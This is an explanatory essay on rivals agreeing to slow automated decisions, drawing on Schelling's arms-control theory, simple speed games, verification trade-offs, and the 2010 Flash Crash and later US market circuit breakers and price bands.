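# Agreements between rivals to limit the speed of automated decisions

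## Why rivals might agree to slow their automated decisions

Many rival organisations now let machines make some of their decisions. Trading firms automate orders to buy and sell, and navies automate missile defence. Under an agreement to limit the speed of automated decisions, rivals slow their own machines by requiring a person to approve a certain step, requiring a certain time to pass, or stopping everything when conditions turn bad. Each side gives something up, since speed is often why it automated. Rivals might still agree because of how two fast systems can behave when they interact.

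Suppose two countries' drones patrol the same strait, and each country has set its drones to answer an attack within one second. One drone mistakes a turn for an attack run and fires. The other side's drone fires back, and ten seconds later the two fleets have fired about ten shots between them while the officers in charge are still reading the first alert. Neither government wants this, though each approved the rule its own drones follow. They have lost control of the decision tempo, which is how quickly a side goes from detecting something to acting on it and how many such decisions it makes in a given time.

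### Flash crashes and flash wars

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, calls such an event a "flash war", after the flash crashes of financial markets. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he wrote that trading algorithms act so fast that microseconds are worth millions of dollars, and that this speed has produced crashes in which prices collapse within minutes, as they did on US exchanges in May 2010. Regulators manage the risk with circuit breakers, which halt trading in a stock when its price moves too quickly, but battlefields have no equivalent.

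The comparison with financial markets explains well how the trouble starts, but it is much less useful for finding a remedy. An exchange runs the market, so it can make accepting halts a condition of entry and then stop all trading at once without asking its members. Nobody has that authority over two opposing armies. Scharre acknowledged to 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that produces a podcast, that there is no good way to call a timeout in a war. Each side would have to stop its own machines and believe that the other had done the same. Pausing is also riskier in war, because a warship that cannot fire for five minutes may be sunk, while a trader who cannot trade for that long still owns the shares.

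Senior American officers mostly say they want people in control, according to Scharre, but he expects competition to push them to automate anyway. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if competitors handed decisions to machines that decided faster but badly. Scharre finds the idea of a speed limit on warfare appealing but admits he does not know how anyone would put one into practice.

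### Checkpoints, delays and halts

Rivals could agree to three kinds of brake on automated decisions. A human checkpoint holds an automated process until a person makes a decision, as when a bank transfer waits for the customer to confirm it. A minimum delay is a required interval between two steps, regardless of who or what takes them. Some safes, for example, open only ten minutes after someone enters the code. A halt stops the process automatically when a condition agreed in advance is met, as when a household circuit breaker cuts the power because the current is too high.

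A checkpoint guarantees that a person is involved, but not that they take time to think, since a tired operator can press "approve" in half a second. A delay provides that time, though perhaps nobody uses it. A halt doesn't slow decisions until things have started to go wrong, so it causes little disruption on an ordinary day but is useless if the damage comes before the trigger.

Military writers say a human is "in the loop" when a system waits for a person's approval, and "on the loop" when it acts unless someone stops it. A bank keeps its customer in the loop if it waits for confirmation before sending money, and on the loop if it sends the money but offers a "cancel" button. Scharre's example of a human on the loop is the automatic mode of a US Navy warship's air and missile defences. Once the crew switches it on, the system detects and shoots down incoming missiles by itself, because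 several may arrive from different directions too quickly for people to respond. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) uses "supervised autonomy" for a machine that works under a person's supervision, and "full autonomy" for one that runs for a while with nobody watching. The difference can be small in practice, since a supervisor who needs ten seconds to understand the screen cannot intervene in an engagement that lasts three.

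Scharre's account of Stanislav Petrov shows how a person can contribute reasoning that an automated alarm lacks. Petrov was on duty in a Soviet warning bunker in September 1983 when the system reported five incoming American missiles. He knew that the satellite network was new and probably unreliable, he thought that an attack with only five missiles made no sense, and the radar stations he called had detected nothing. He told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. A human checkpoint does not guarantee this kind of judgement, however. Horowitz and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency of operators to defer to the machine in a crisis instead of using their own judgement.

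### Schelling on haste

The theory behind such agreements predates automated decisions. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) begins his analysis with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave, and the householder would rather let him. Yet each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

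The fear becomes dangerous when a government could gain by striking sooner. "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war", argued Schelling (1960) in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*. A government that receives a false alarm can wait for better evidence if striking an hour sooner brings no advantage, but if an hour's delay might lose the war, it comes under terrible pressure to strike and knows that the other side does too. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Morton Halperin wrote that the most mischievous feature of the strategic weapons of the day was the enormous advantage they might give to whoever started a war. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, quotes the passage as the core of early arms-control thinking. The Harvard Crimson's *Necessity of First Strike Increases Threat* (1961) reported a more concrete version that Halperin gave to a student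 audience that December. Both superpowers still relied on bombers, which were vulnerable until they left the ground, so a nation might feel compelled to attack when a few days' wait would have shown it had no need to.

Schelling wrote that some weapons create a "premium on haste" in a crisis, a phrase quoted on the website Athenarium. His historical example in *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026), was the summer of 1914. Railways could carry an army to the frontier in days, the side that arrived first gained an advantage, and nobody could pause the timetable without wrecking it. Countries prepared for war by taking the same steps they would take to start one, so a precaution looked like an attack. Schelling thought that if the great powers had been islands, the same technology would have favoured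 the defender and nobody would have had to hurry.

His main remedy was to build forces that could survive a first strike, such as hardened silos, submarines and aircraft already in the air, rather than to limit speed. A country that can absorb an attack and still retaliate can follow the rule "When in doubt, wait", and its enemy, knowing this, can wait too. A government can do much of this without a treaty or inspections. An agreement to limit speed matters most where that remedy is missing, or where acting fast brings advantages unrelated to the survival of weapons.

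Schelling also tested whether mutual fear feeds on itself. It did not when he gave each side a known probability of attacking by mistake or madness and let both calculate whether to attack. Either the probabilities were low enough for both to hold back, or one was high enough that both attacked at once. Fear did spiral when he added an imperfect warning system, which could miss a real attack or sound a false alarm. For a given budget, fewer misses mean more false alarms. A side that grows more afraid will rationally accept more false alarms, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake and gives the other side reason to adjust its own system in the same direction. Depending on the numbers, this process either settles down or keeps escalating. The warning system in his model closely resembles an automated system with an adjustable alarm threshold.

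Robert Jervis, a political scientist, accepted this argument but doubted how widely it applied. Arms controllers rarely compared the danger of haste with other causes of war. Some states are simply aggressive, and concessions to their supposed fears can go badly, as British policy did in the 1930s. Even 1914 is an ambiguous example of a war caused by haste, and historians still argue over it. Some people have also long worried that safety at the nuclear level makes smaller wars less frightening and so more likely. Schelling partly agreed, writing that a canoe can be safer than a rowboat if it makes the passengers more careful.

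### Two games about speed

Whether an agreement to slow down can hold depends on what each side gains by breaking it. Two small games illustrate different cases. In each, two rivals choose between slow and fast at the same time. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the side that picks the row, and higher numbers are better.

In the prisoner's dilemma the payoffs are these:

| | Rival slow | Rival fast |
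|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Fast** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its rival is slow, a side gets 5 by being fast and 3 by being slow; if its rival is fast, it gets 1 by being fast and 0 by being slow. Each side does better by being fast whatever the other does, so both choose speed and get 1, when both could have had 3 by going slow. A promise to go slow doesn't change this by itself, because a side still gains from defection (breaking the agreement for an advantage) even if its rival keeps the promise.

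The assurance game differs in one important respect. The best outcome for each side is now the one in which both are slow:

| | Rival slow | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Fast** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whether a side should slow down depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to do the same. If that probability is *p*, slowing earns 4*p* on average, while speed earns 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Slowing is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 1 + 2*p*, which means *p* must be at least 50%. Schelling's own surprise-attack example has the same threshold. He valued peace at 1, a successful surprise at 0.5, mutual attack at 0 and being the victim at −0.5. With those values, holding back made sense as long as the other side's chance of attacking was below one half.

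The 50% threshold depends on these particular numbers. If being slow against a fast rival is worth −3 instead of 0, each side needs to be 80% sure that the other will slow before it will do so itself. If that value stays at 0 but both governments have come to fear a flash war, so that the fast-against-fast outcome is worth 0.5 instead of 1, the threshold falls to one third.

Whether real rivals have reason to slow down depends first on whether the faster side can win something decisive from the slower one. If both are nuclear powers with submarines at sea, it probably can't. A ship with missiles already flying towards it has no reason to slow down, whatever anyone has promised. The decision also depends on what would happen to the slower side, and this may differ enough between the two rivals that they face different games. Horowitz and colleagues expect risky automation to appeal most to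 states that doubt their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. Jervis points out that early theorists left out what each side expects from continued peace. A power that thinks time is against it puts a lower value on the outcome in which both wait, and if that value falls from 4 to below 3, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

Technology and policy can also turn the prisoner's dilemma above into an assurance game, in which each side does best to stay slow if the other does. Suppose the fast side's move succeeds only 40% of the time, and otherwise leaves both sides where they would have been if both had been fast. Speed against a slow rival is then worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Schelling concluded from the same arithmetic that a side that can visibly reduce its own ability to surprise the other should do so, even at its own expense,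 just as a distrustful business partner should buy the other a padlock for their shared vault if the other cannot afford one.

Unreliable machines can also undermine the assurance game. In Schelling's example, the two sides can still choose restraint if each has a 20% chance of attacking by mistake. If the chance is 80% for each side, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, although neither side's wishes have changed.

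### Proof of compliance as a danger

Rivals could reassure each other through verification, the means by which one party establishes whether another is complying. Verification would raise *p* in the assurance game. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it would let the rivals punish cheating if they discovered it soon enough. Coe and Vaynman (2019) therefore argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating cannot explain why states so seldom limit their arms, since a state that wants to prove its compliance can allow inspections. That leaves the question of why such a state would refuse them.

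Their answer is that the inspector sees too much. In their model one state could arm and another watches it. The state that could arm will keep a deal only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

The right side of the inequality is the temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm in secret costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ, and success yields *W* instead of *V*, the value the cheat receives if the deal collapses. The left side is what cheating puts at risk. *S* is the gain from having a deal, which is the most the watcher can offer as a reward. The cheat forfeits it if the attempt succeeds and so becomes visible, or if it fails and monitoring catches it, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ discounts the future. Monitoring must be good enough to satisfy this inequality, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The security requirement limits monitoring, which must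 not reveal so much that the watcher would do better to attack, or to arm in response, than to keep the deal. No deal is possible when the least monitoring that reassures one side is more than the other can safely allow.

In the model, rivals could always reach a deal if inspections revealed nothing of military use, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a side would see cheating at once and respond as fast as it would have without an agreement, so signing would leave it no worse off. This is less certain when both sides limit the speed of their decisions, because a side that complies has slowed its own machines. If it cannot speed them up again in time, it is worse off than if it had never signed.

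Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured anyone, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure does not measure how much of the arming the trade-off caused, though the case histories make the trade-off hard to dismiss as a cause.

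By their criteria, automated decisions look hard to limit. A capability needs closer inspection if it is small, quick to deploy or similar to something permitted, so they expect warships to be easier to control than cyber weapons. A human checkpoint may be a few lines of software in a command system. To confirm that a missile battery waits for a person, an inspector might have to see how the battery picks its targets and how long it takes, which an attacker would also want to know.

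Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, apply the trade-off to military AI and still think some limits are feasible, such as limits on computing hardware or on features that outsiders can observe, like a system's size or behaviour. They add that restraint is fragile when a side can break it by accident. Germany and Britain both entered the Second World War hoping to spare each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler ordered the Blitz. A timer or automatic stop that failed during a crisis would likewise look to the other side much like deliberate cheating.

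## The 2010 Flash Crash and the exchanges' separate brakes

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and then recovered within about half an hour, with no news to explain either movement. Two exchanges applied separate brakes as prices fell. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped trading in its main stock-index contract for five seconds. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed trading in some individual shares while competing exchanges kept trading at full speed.

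Staff of two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash together. Most of the accepted chronology comes from their final report, which came out on 30 September 2010 and appears in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

### The sale of futures

By 2:00 p.m. in New York that day, the Dow Jones index of large companies was already down 161 points, or about 1.5%, according to SEC testimony to Congress. At 2:32 the fund manager Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index, so its price follows the American stock market as a whole.

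The company left the selling to an algorithm. According to the joint report, which *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reprints at length, the algorithm aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. If other firms bought its contracts and quickly resold them to each other, volume rose and the algorithm sold faster.

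A formula in *Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* (2013) captures the loop:

v(next) ≈ 0.08 × (N × v(now) + usual volume).

*v* is the number of contracts the algorithm sells in one step, and *N* is the amount of further trading each contract sets off. If *N* is 10, sales level off at five times what they would be without the resale. If *N* is above 12.5, sales grow at every step until something outside the formula stops them.

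In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, according to the joint report, high-frequency traders (firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second) traded more than 27,000 contracts, almost half of the total, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. These firms usually resell what they buy quickly. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade by account, and found that the combined net holdings of all short-term intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts. Longer-term investors had to buy the rest of the 75,000 contracts, but they were not arriving fast enough.

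Other firms spread the fall from Chicago to New York by buying the cheapened E-minis while selling shares or SPY, a fund that holds the same 500 companies. This kind of trading, called arbitrage, normally keeps the prices of equivalent assets in line. By 2:45:28 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buyers' standing offers in the E-mini had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

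### Five seconds in Chicago

By the last second before the pause, it took little selling to move the price. Duffy (2010), CME's executive chairman, described that second to Congress five days later in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*. The E-mini index contract was trading just under 1,070 when several firms sold it down to 1,062. That triggered a stop order, an instruction to sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. The order was for 150 contracts and pushed the price to 1,058.25, which triggered a second stop order of the same size that pushed it to 1,056. In about half a second, the E-mini had lost 12.75 points on sales of only 1,100 contracts.

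CME had built its brake for this kind of chain reaction. If stop orders were about to move the price by more than six index points, its computers stopped matching buyers with sellers for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during that time. An auction then set a single opening price, as at the start of a trading day, and normal trading resumed. On 6 May the E-mini reopened at 2:45:33 with a price of 1,056.75 and gained more than 40 points in three minutes.

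The timing suggests that the pause stopped the crash, and the regulators' staff credited it with giving firms time to reassess. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), which examined the orders millisecond by millisecond, is more cautious. Orders for SPY on Nasdaq, a rival of the NYSE with computers in New Jersey, normally changed within 7 or 8 milliseconds of a price change in Chicago. That response continued until the pause, disappeared after it and did not return until about 2:55. For roughly three minutes, buyers paid more for SPY than for the equivalent E-minis, at times by five index points or more. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin suspect that arbitrage firms had reached their internal risk limits and could not trade on the difference.

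Aldrich and colleagues also found another possible explanation for the recovery. Public reports of SPY trades had begun to run late as the crash started, so some traders may have been looking at old prices without knowing it. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds, and the reports began to be marked as late. The label, the pause or both may have brought buyers back. They call their evidence on this preliminary, but it is a good reason not to conclude from the timing alone that the pause caused the recovery.

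### Slow trading in New York

Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 a minute later. A share of Apple sold for almost $100,000. These prices came from stub quotes, which are placeholder offers far from any realistic value. Market makers (firms that undertake to quote prices continuously) posted them because the rules required them to quote something. Once the real offers were gone, automatic orders traded against the placeholders.

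Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but CME cancelled none of its own.

The stock and futures markets did share one brake. A 10% fall in the Dow could halt the whole stock market, and CME's rules stopped its index futures whenever that happened. But the Dow fell by just under 10%, and so late in the day only a 20% fall would have triggered a halt. No rule halted stocks when futures paused, so the five-second pause in Chicago did not stop trading in any shares.

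That left the NYSE's slow mode, which it called liquidity replenishment points. Liquidity is the supply of orders ready to trade near the current price. When a share's price moved too far too quickly, the NYSE switched the share from automatic trading to an auction, in which people on the trading floor could look for more buyers. This was closer to a human checkpoint than to a halt, and it applied only on the NYSE. American rules normally stop an exchange from trading at a worse price than one on offer elsewhere, but they protect only offers that a computer can accept at once, so competitors could ignore the NYSE's prices for a share it had slowed.

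Nasdaq and another exchange, BATS, had already stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, the NYSE's all-electronic affiliate, under a "self-help" rule that lets an exchange bypass one that responds too slowly. The rule makes sense for an isolated technical fault, but on 6 May it removed a connection between markets at about the time it was most needed.

### Did the slow mode drain liquidity?

Duffy argued to Congress that when the NYSE slowed down, orders moved to electronic venues with fewer buyers, which worsened the falls in certain shares. He had an interest in this explanation, since regulators were asking whether the crash had begun in his own exchange's futures. The NYSE disagreed about its slow mode but agreed that coordination was needed. WatersTechnology's *Industry Seeks Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* reported soon afterwards that NYSE managers wanted brakes that covered the whole market.

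The regulators' preliminary staff report of 18 May listed differences in how exchanges slowed trading as a possible aggravating factor. The final report put much more weight on pauses inside the trading firms. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved abnormally, each with its own triggers. That afternoon, some firms offered worse prices and others withdrew completely. One firm can pull back without much effect, but when many do so at once, there may be nobody left to buy. Uncoordinated pauses did drain liquidity, but mostly through the firms' decisions rather than the exchanges'.

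The pattern of absurd prices also counts against the slow mode as the main cause. Exchange-traded funds such as SPY, which are baskets of shares, accounted for a disproportionate number of the cancelled trades, and most of them were listed on NYSE Arca, outside the slow mode. Apple was listed on Nasdaq, so the NYSE's auction can't have pushed its orders or those for the Arca funds into the placeholders. The auction could still have made things worse for an NYSE share such as Accenture, which is enough for Duffy's argument.

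Later research supports a broader worry about fragmentation, the splitting of trade in one share between many venues. Madhavan found that measures of fragmentation help explain which securities had extreme price movements, in a study summarised in the CFA Institute's *Exchange Traded Funds Market Structure and the Flash Crash*. In *The flash crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) offer "suggestive evidence" that the crash became severe because arbitrage between markets broke down. They date the break between the E-mini and SPY to about 2:44:27, a minute before CME's pause, so the pause cannot have caused it. A seller on one venue could then reach only the buyers on that venue. Yueshen estimated in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that this cost the large seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. None of this isolates the effect of the NYSE's slow mode, since arbitrage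 can fail for other reasons.

Other stoppages give mixed evidence on whether trading moves when one exchange stops. In July 2015 the NYSE went down for three hours, and an SEC report found that trading in NYSE-listed shares appeared to move to other exchanges, according to MLex's *NYSE-listed stocks migrated to other exchanges during July 8 trading halt*. European exchanges broke down repeatedly in 2011. One morning, when the main market failed to open, prices on the alternative venues hardly moved because traders had no price they trusted. Orders seem to leave a stopped exchange, at least when traders trust the price elsewhere. Whether the price then collapses probably depends on how many of those orders are to sell immediately, and on 6 May a great many were automatic.

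### The causes and the choice of brake

Researchers still disagree about what started the crash, and the possible causes point to different remedies. If the large sale was responsible, the simplest brake would have been inside the selling algorithm, where a minimum price or a minimum time for completing the sale would have broken the loop between volume and selling. The day's total volume is a poor guide to how many buyers were present at 2:45, but defenders of Waddell & Reed usually rely on it to argue that the firm's order was small. Its 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day. Aldrich and colleagues found the regulators' explanation, a large sale in an already strained market, consistent with their data, and they reproduced a similar crash in a simulation.

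The evidence is mixed on whether fast traders should be slowed down all the time. Slides for Kirilenko's study, under the title *The Flash Crash*, state that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, and the published version found that they traded in the same pattern as on the three days before. But that pattern included buying just before prices rose and holding very little for long. Such firms add much volume but can absorb only a small part of a large sale. A permanent delay might have reduced the volume that fed the algorithm, but it would not have produced a buyer for the remaining contracts. A pause at least gives slower investors time to notice that prices are low.

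In 2015 the US government added a third suspect, Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London. Prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply by placing orders one intends to cancel. If his orders caused the crash, the remedy would be better policing of orders, with brakes only as a backstop. Aldrich and colleagues tested this by measuring what usually happened to E-mini prices after sell orders piled up at the levels where he placed his. An extra 2,400 contracts, his typical amount, was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points over the next five seconds (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). The price had fallen by about 500 basis points before the pause. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but the plea doesn't establish how much his orders contributed to the crash. Such a small average effect makes him an unlikely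 main cause, although the researchers cannot rule out that an algorithm reacted unusually to his orders.

A halt is the only brake that might have helped under all three explanations, because it works even when nobody knows the cause. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, reached roughly this conclusion in his *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, which found no single cause and asked for "deep breath mechanisms", including a more standardised brief halt.

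### Slowing down alone

CME could act alone because the E-mini traded nowhere else. Nobody could sell one during the five-second pause, so no trader lost an advantage by waiting. The NYSE was one of about a dozen exchanges offering the same shares, so an investor in a hurry could trade on another. This difference probably matters more than the speed or design of either brake, because a unilateral pause is safest for a party that controls the whole activity.

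The day is still weak evidence about how much harm the NYSE did by slowing down alone. We can't know what would have happened on 6 May without the slow mode, and the shares that triggered it were by definition already falling fast, so comparing them with calmer shares would make almost any brake look harmful. The NYSE continued to believe that the slow mode helped, and gave it up only under pressure from the SEC as regulators prepared price limits for all exchanges, according to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Retiring LRP Ahead of Limit Measures*.

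The crash also does not show what a rival would do to a slower opponent on purpose. The other exchanges were not trying to hurt the NYSE's customers; ordinary routing rules were enough to make their computers send orders around the NYSE. The exchanges could also cancel the worst trades afterwards, whereas a missile strike on a ship cannot be undone.

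## Market-wide trading halts and price bands after 2010

After the 2010 crash, American regulators and exchanges agreed on two limits on trading that apply across all the country's stock exchanges at once. A market-wide halt stops trading in all shares when the market falls too far in a day. Limit-up/limit-down applies to individual shares, forbidding trades too far from a share's recent price and pausing the share if trading gets stuck at the edge of the permitted range. Both have since operated in crises, so researchers have been able to measure their effects.

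### One trigger for the whole market

A market-wide halt depends on how far the S&P 500 index has fallen since the previous day's close. A fall of 7% stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. If the index closed at 6,000 on Monday, Tuesday's thresholds are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, and neither applies between 3:25 p.m. and the 4:00 p.m. close.

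The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from six investment and trading firms, describes how a market-wide halt works. From 9:30 a.m., when regular trading opens, a central data processor receives a new index value every second. Once the index crosses a threshold, the processor alerts the exchanges. The exchange that lists a share (Nasdaq for Apple, for instance) orders a halt in it, and the others stop trading it too. After 15 minutes the listing exchange holds an auction to find a new price. In practice its competitors resume only after that, so no exchange can win orders by reopening early.

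Options exchanges must halt trading whenever trading in the underlying shares halts. In the market-wide halts of March 2020, this rule covered about 900,000 different options. Futures trading was halted manually. NYSE staff opened a conference line as the index neared the threshold, and CME staff stopped futures trading when they heard the halt announced. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts during these delays across the four halts. CME let those trades stand, but the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts began. Cancelling late trades is an easy way to reduce the temptation to cheat, since nobody profits from an order that slips through.

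The thresholds for market-wide halts took decades to settle. The first version, in 1988, set them in index points, equal at the time to falls of about 12% and 19% in the Dow. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the numbers in early 1997, but not by enough. That October the market halted after a fall of only 4.5% and then closed early, and most people in the industry concluded that it should have stayed open. The exchanges then chose 10%, 20% and 30%, which proved too loose in 2010. The present levels date from 2012.

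A common trigger also needs a measurement that everyone accepts. A private company calculates the S&P 500 in three data centres, but the MWCB Working Group still called the index a single point of failure because no independent organisation could calculate it if the company's systems failed. The company said it would arrange a separate calculation.

### How a price band works

The LULD Plan, the rulebook for limit-up/limit-down, sets a price band around a share's average trading price over the past five minutes, called the reference price. For shares in a large company, the band is 5% either way. If the reference price is $50, no exchange may execute a trade below $47.50 or above $52.50.

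Now a fund starts selling heavily, and the cheapest offer drops to $47.50, but nobody is willing to pay that much. The share enters a limit state for up to 15 seconds, during which it can still trade at $47.50 but not below. If buyers take all the shares on offer at that price, or the sellers withdraw them, normal trading continues. If any of those offers remain after 15 seconds, the listing exchange pauses trading in the share everywhere for five minutes. It can extend the pause by another five minutes before reopening the share. The same procedure applies in reverse when buyers push the price up to $52.50.

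The band moves with the price, but the processors update the reference price only when the new average differs from the current one by at least 1%, and at most once every 30 seconds. If the average in the example falls to $49.70, the band stays the same. If it falls to $49.40, the band becomes $46.93 to $51.87.

Limit-up/limit-down restricts the speed of a price fall rather than its size, because its bands follow the average price over the previous five minutes. A share that loses a steady 1% a minute stays about 2.5% below that average, inside a 5% band, and could lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without a pause. A share that drops 6% in ten seconds hits the band immediately. In 2010 Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent, and a 5% band would have stopped it near $38.

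The 5% band generally applies to shares in large companies. Shares in smaller companies usually have a 10% band, and very cheap shares have a wider one. For large companies, the band doubles in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

Pauses are routine, averaging about 43 per trading day in 2025. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counted 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses that year, up from 75,217 and 8,787 in 2024. Only 11% of limit states turned into pauses, so in the other 89% somebody took or withdrew the offers within 15 seconds. Few people could read a screen, understand the problem and place an order in that time, so algorithms probably resolved most of these limit states. The five-minute pause is for the ones they didn't resolve. About 65% of pauses were in shares of smaller companies priced at $3 or more, although these made up only 41% of all securities.

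### Why the exchanges comply

The exchanges compete for the same orders, and in 2010 the NYSE lost orders when it slowed down alone. Since then they have bound themselves through Rule 608, which lets competing exchanges file a joint plan that becomes binding once the SEC approves it. They filed the plan for limit-up/limit-down in April 2011. The SEC approved it as a pilot in 2012 and made it permanent in 2019. According to Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), a change to the plan needs the signature of every participant as well as the SEC's approval. Seventeen exchanges and the brokerage industry's self-regulator signed that amendment. Any one of them could have blocked it, but this veto is a less serious weakness than it would be in a treaty between hostile states, because all the parties answer to one regulator.

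Compliance with a halt is also unusually easy to verify. The reforms that followed the crash included the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that lets the SEC trace orders across American markets. If an exchange kept trading through a halt, there would be a record of every trade. Exchanges open their records to a regulator rather than a competitor, which mostly avoids the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspection reveals too much.

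The data processors run four tests of the market-wide halt each year, and every exchange must join at least two. In 2019, while preparing their first test of the morning after a 20% fall, the exchanges discovered that they had different plans for reopening, although they had agreed more than 30 years earlier on when to halt trading. They adopted a common procedure in March 2020, the same month that the market halted four times.

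### The 1,278 pauses of August 2015

Price bands had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower during a worldwide sell-off. Limit-up/limit-down paused trading 1,278 times that day. Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs* quotes an estimate, cited by an SEC commissioner, that exchange-traded funds accounted for more than 1,000 of these pauses, or about 85%. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* puts the number of affected funds and similar products at 327, which would mean that each stopped about three times. (The Trade also attributes all 1,278 pauses to them, which doesn't fit the 85% estimate.)

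Traders normally value an exchange-traded fund by adding up the prices of the shares it holds. On the morning of August 24, 2015, many of those prices were missing. The SEC found that nearly half of the securities in the funds had not started trading when the NYSE opened, because of safeguards against sudden sell-offs, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Some funds then sold for far less than the value of their holdings. The exchanges had solved the problem of 2010, when one venue slowed trading in a share while others kept trading it, but they could still halt a share while a fund that held it kept trading.

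Missing prices were probably not the only cause. InvestmentNews notes that a large fund of Nasdaq shares was also extremely volatile, even though the NYSE's opening safeguards did not apply to those shares. Gerig and Murphy found in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* that the pauses came from a surge in trading combined with a withdrawal of standing orders. Trading in a fund was also more likely to pause if the fund's price usually moved with the S&P 500.

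Many shares had trouble reopening after a pause, according to Bauguess (2020) in *Financial Markets Functioning Well in a Pandemic*. A share that reopens at a bad price can hit its new band almost at once and pause again. The exchanges responded with changes to their reopening auctions, including a joint amendment that the SEC (2017) published for comment. Some exchanges now extend an auction when the price would land outside a set range, which gives more buyers and sellers time to arrive. In March 2020, funds with this kind of auction were less likely to pause again within five or thirty minutes than funds without it. Because the funds were on different exchanges, other differences between the funds may have contributed.

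### The four halts of March 2020

Fear of COVID-19 set off the 7% halt four times in eight trading days. The index never reached the 13% threshold.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

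The market-wide halts worked, with small lapses. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. However, Connault (2020), an economist at the exchange IEX, found a trade in eBay shares on one exchange more than 60 milliseconds after Nasdaq, which lists them, had stopped trading.

Connault also found a larger flaw in the trigger. Until a share has traded that day, the index uses the share's previous closing price. Many NYSE shares open through a partly manual auction that can take minutes, so at 9:30:01 on 9 March the index was down only 3.6%. SPY, a fund that holds the same companies, had been down more than 7% since about 9:10. With up-to-date prices for every share, the halt would have come at 9:30:01, more than four minutes earlier than it did.

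Futures prices could not reflect the full fall either. CME had an overnight limit of 5% on the E-mini, and the price reached it before each of the three morning halts. Traders knew the market would open at least 5% lower, but not whether it would open 7% lower and halt. CME has since raised the limit to 7%. It now reopens its index futures five minutes before shares resume, so that futures prices can guide the auctions.

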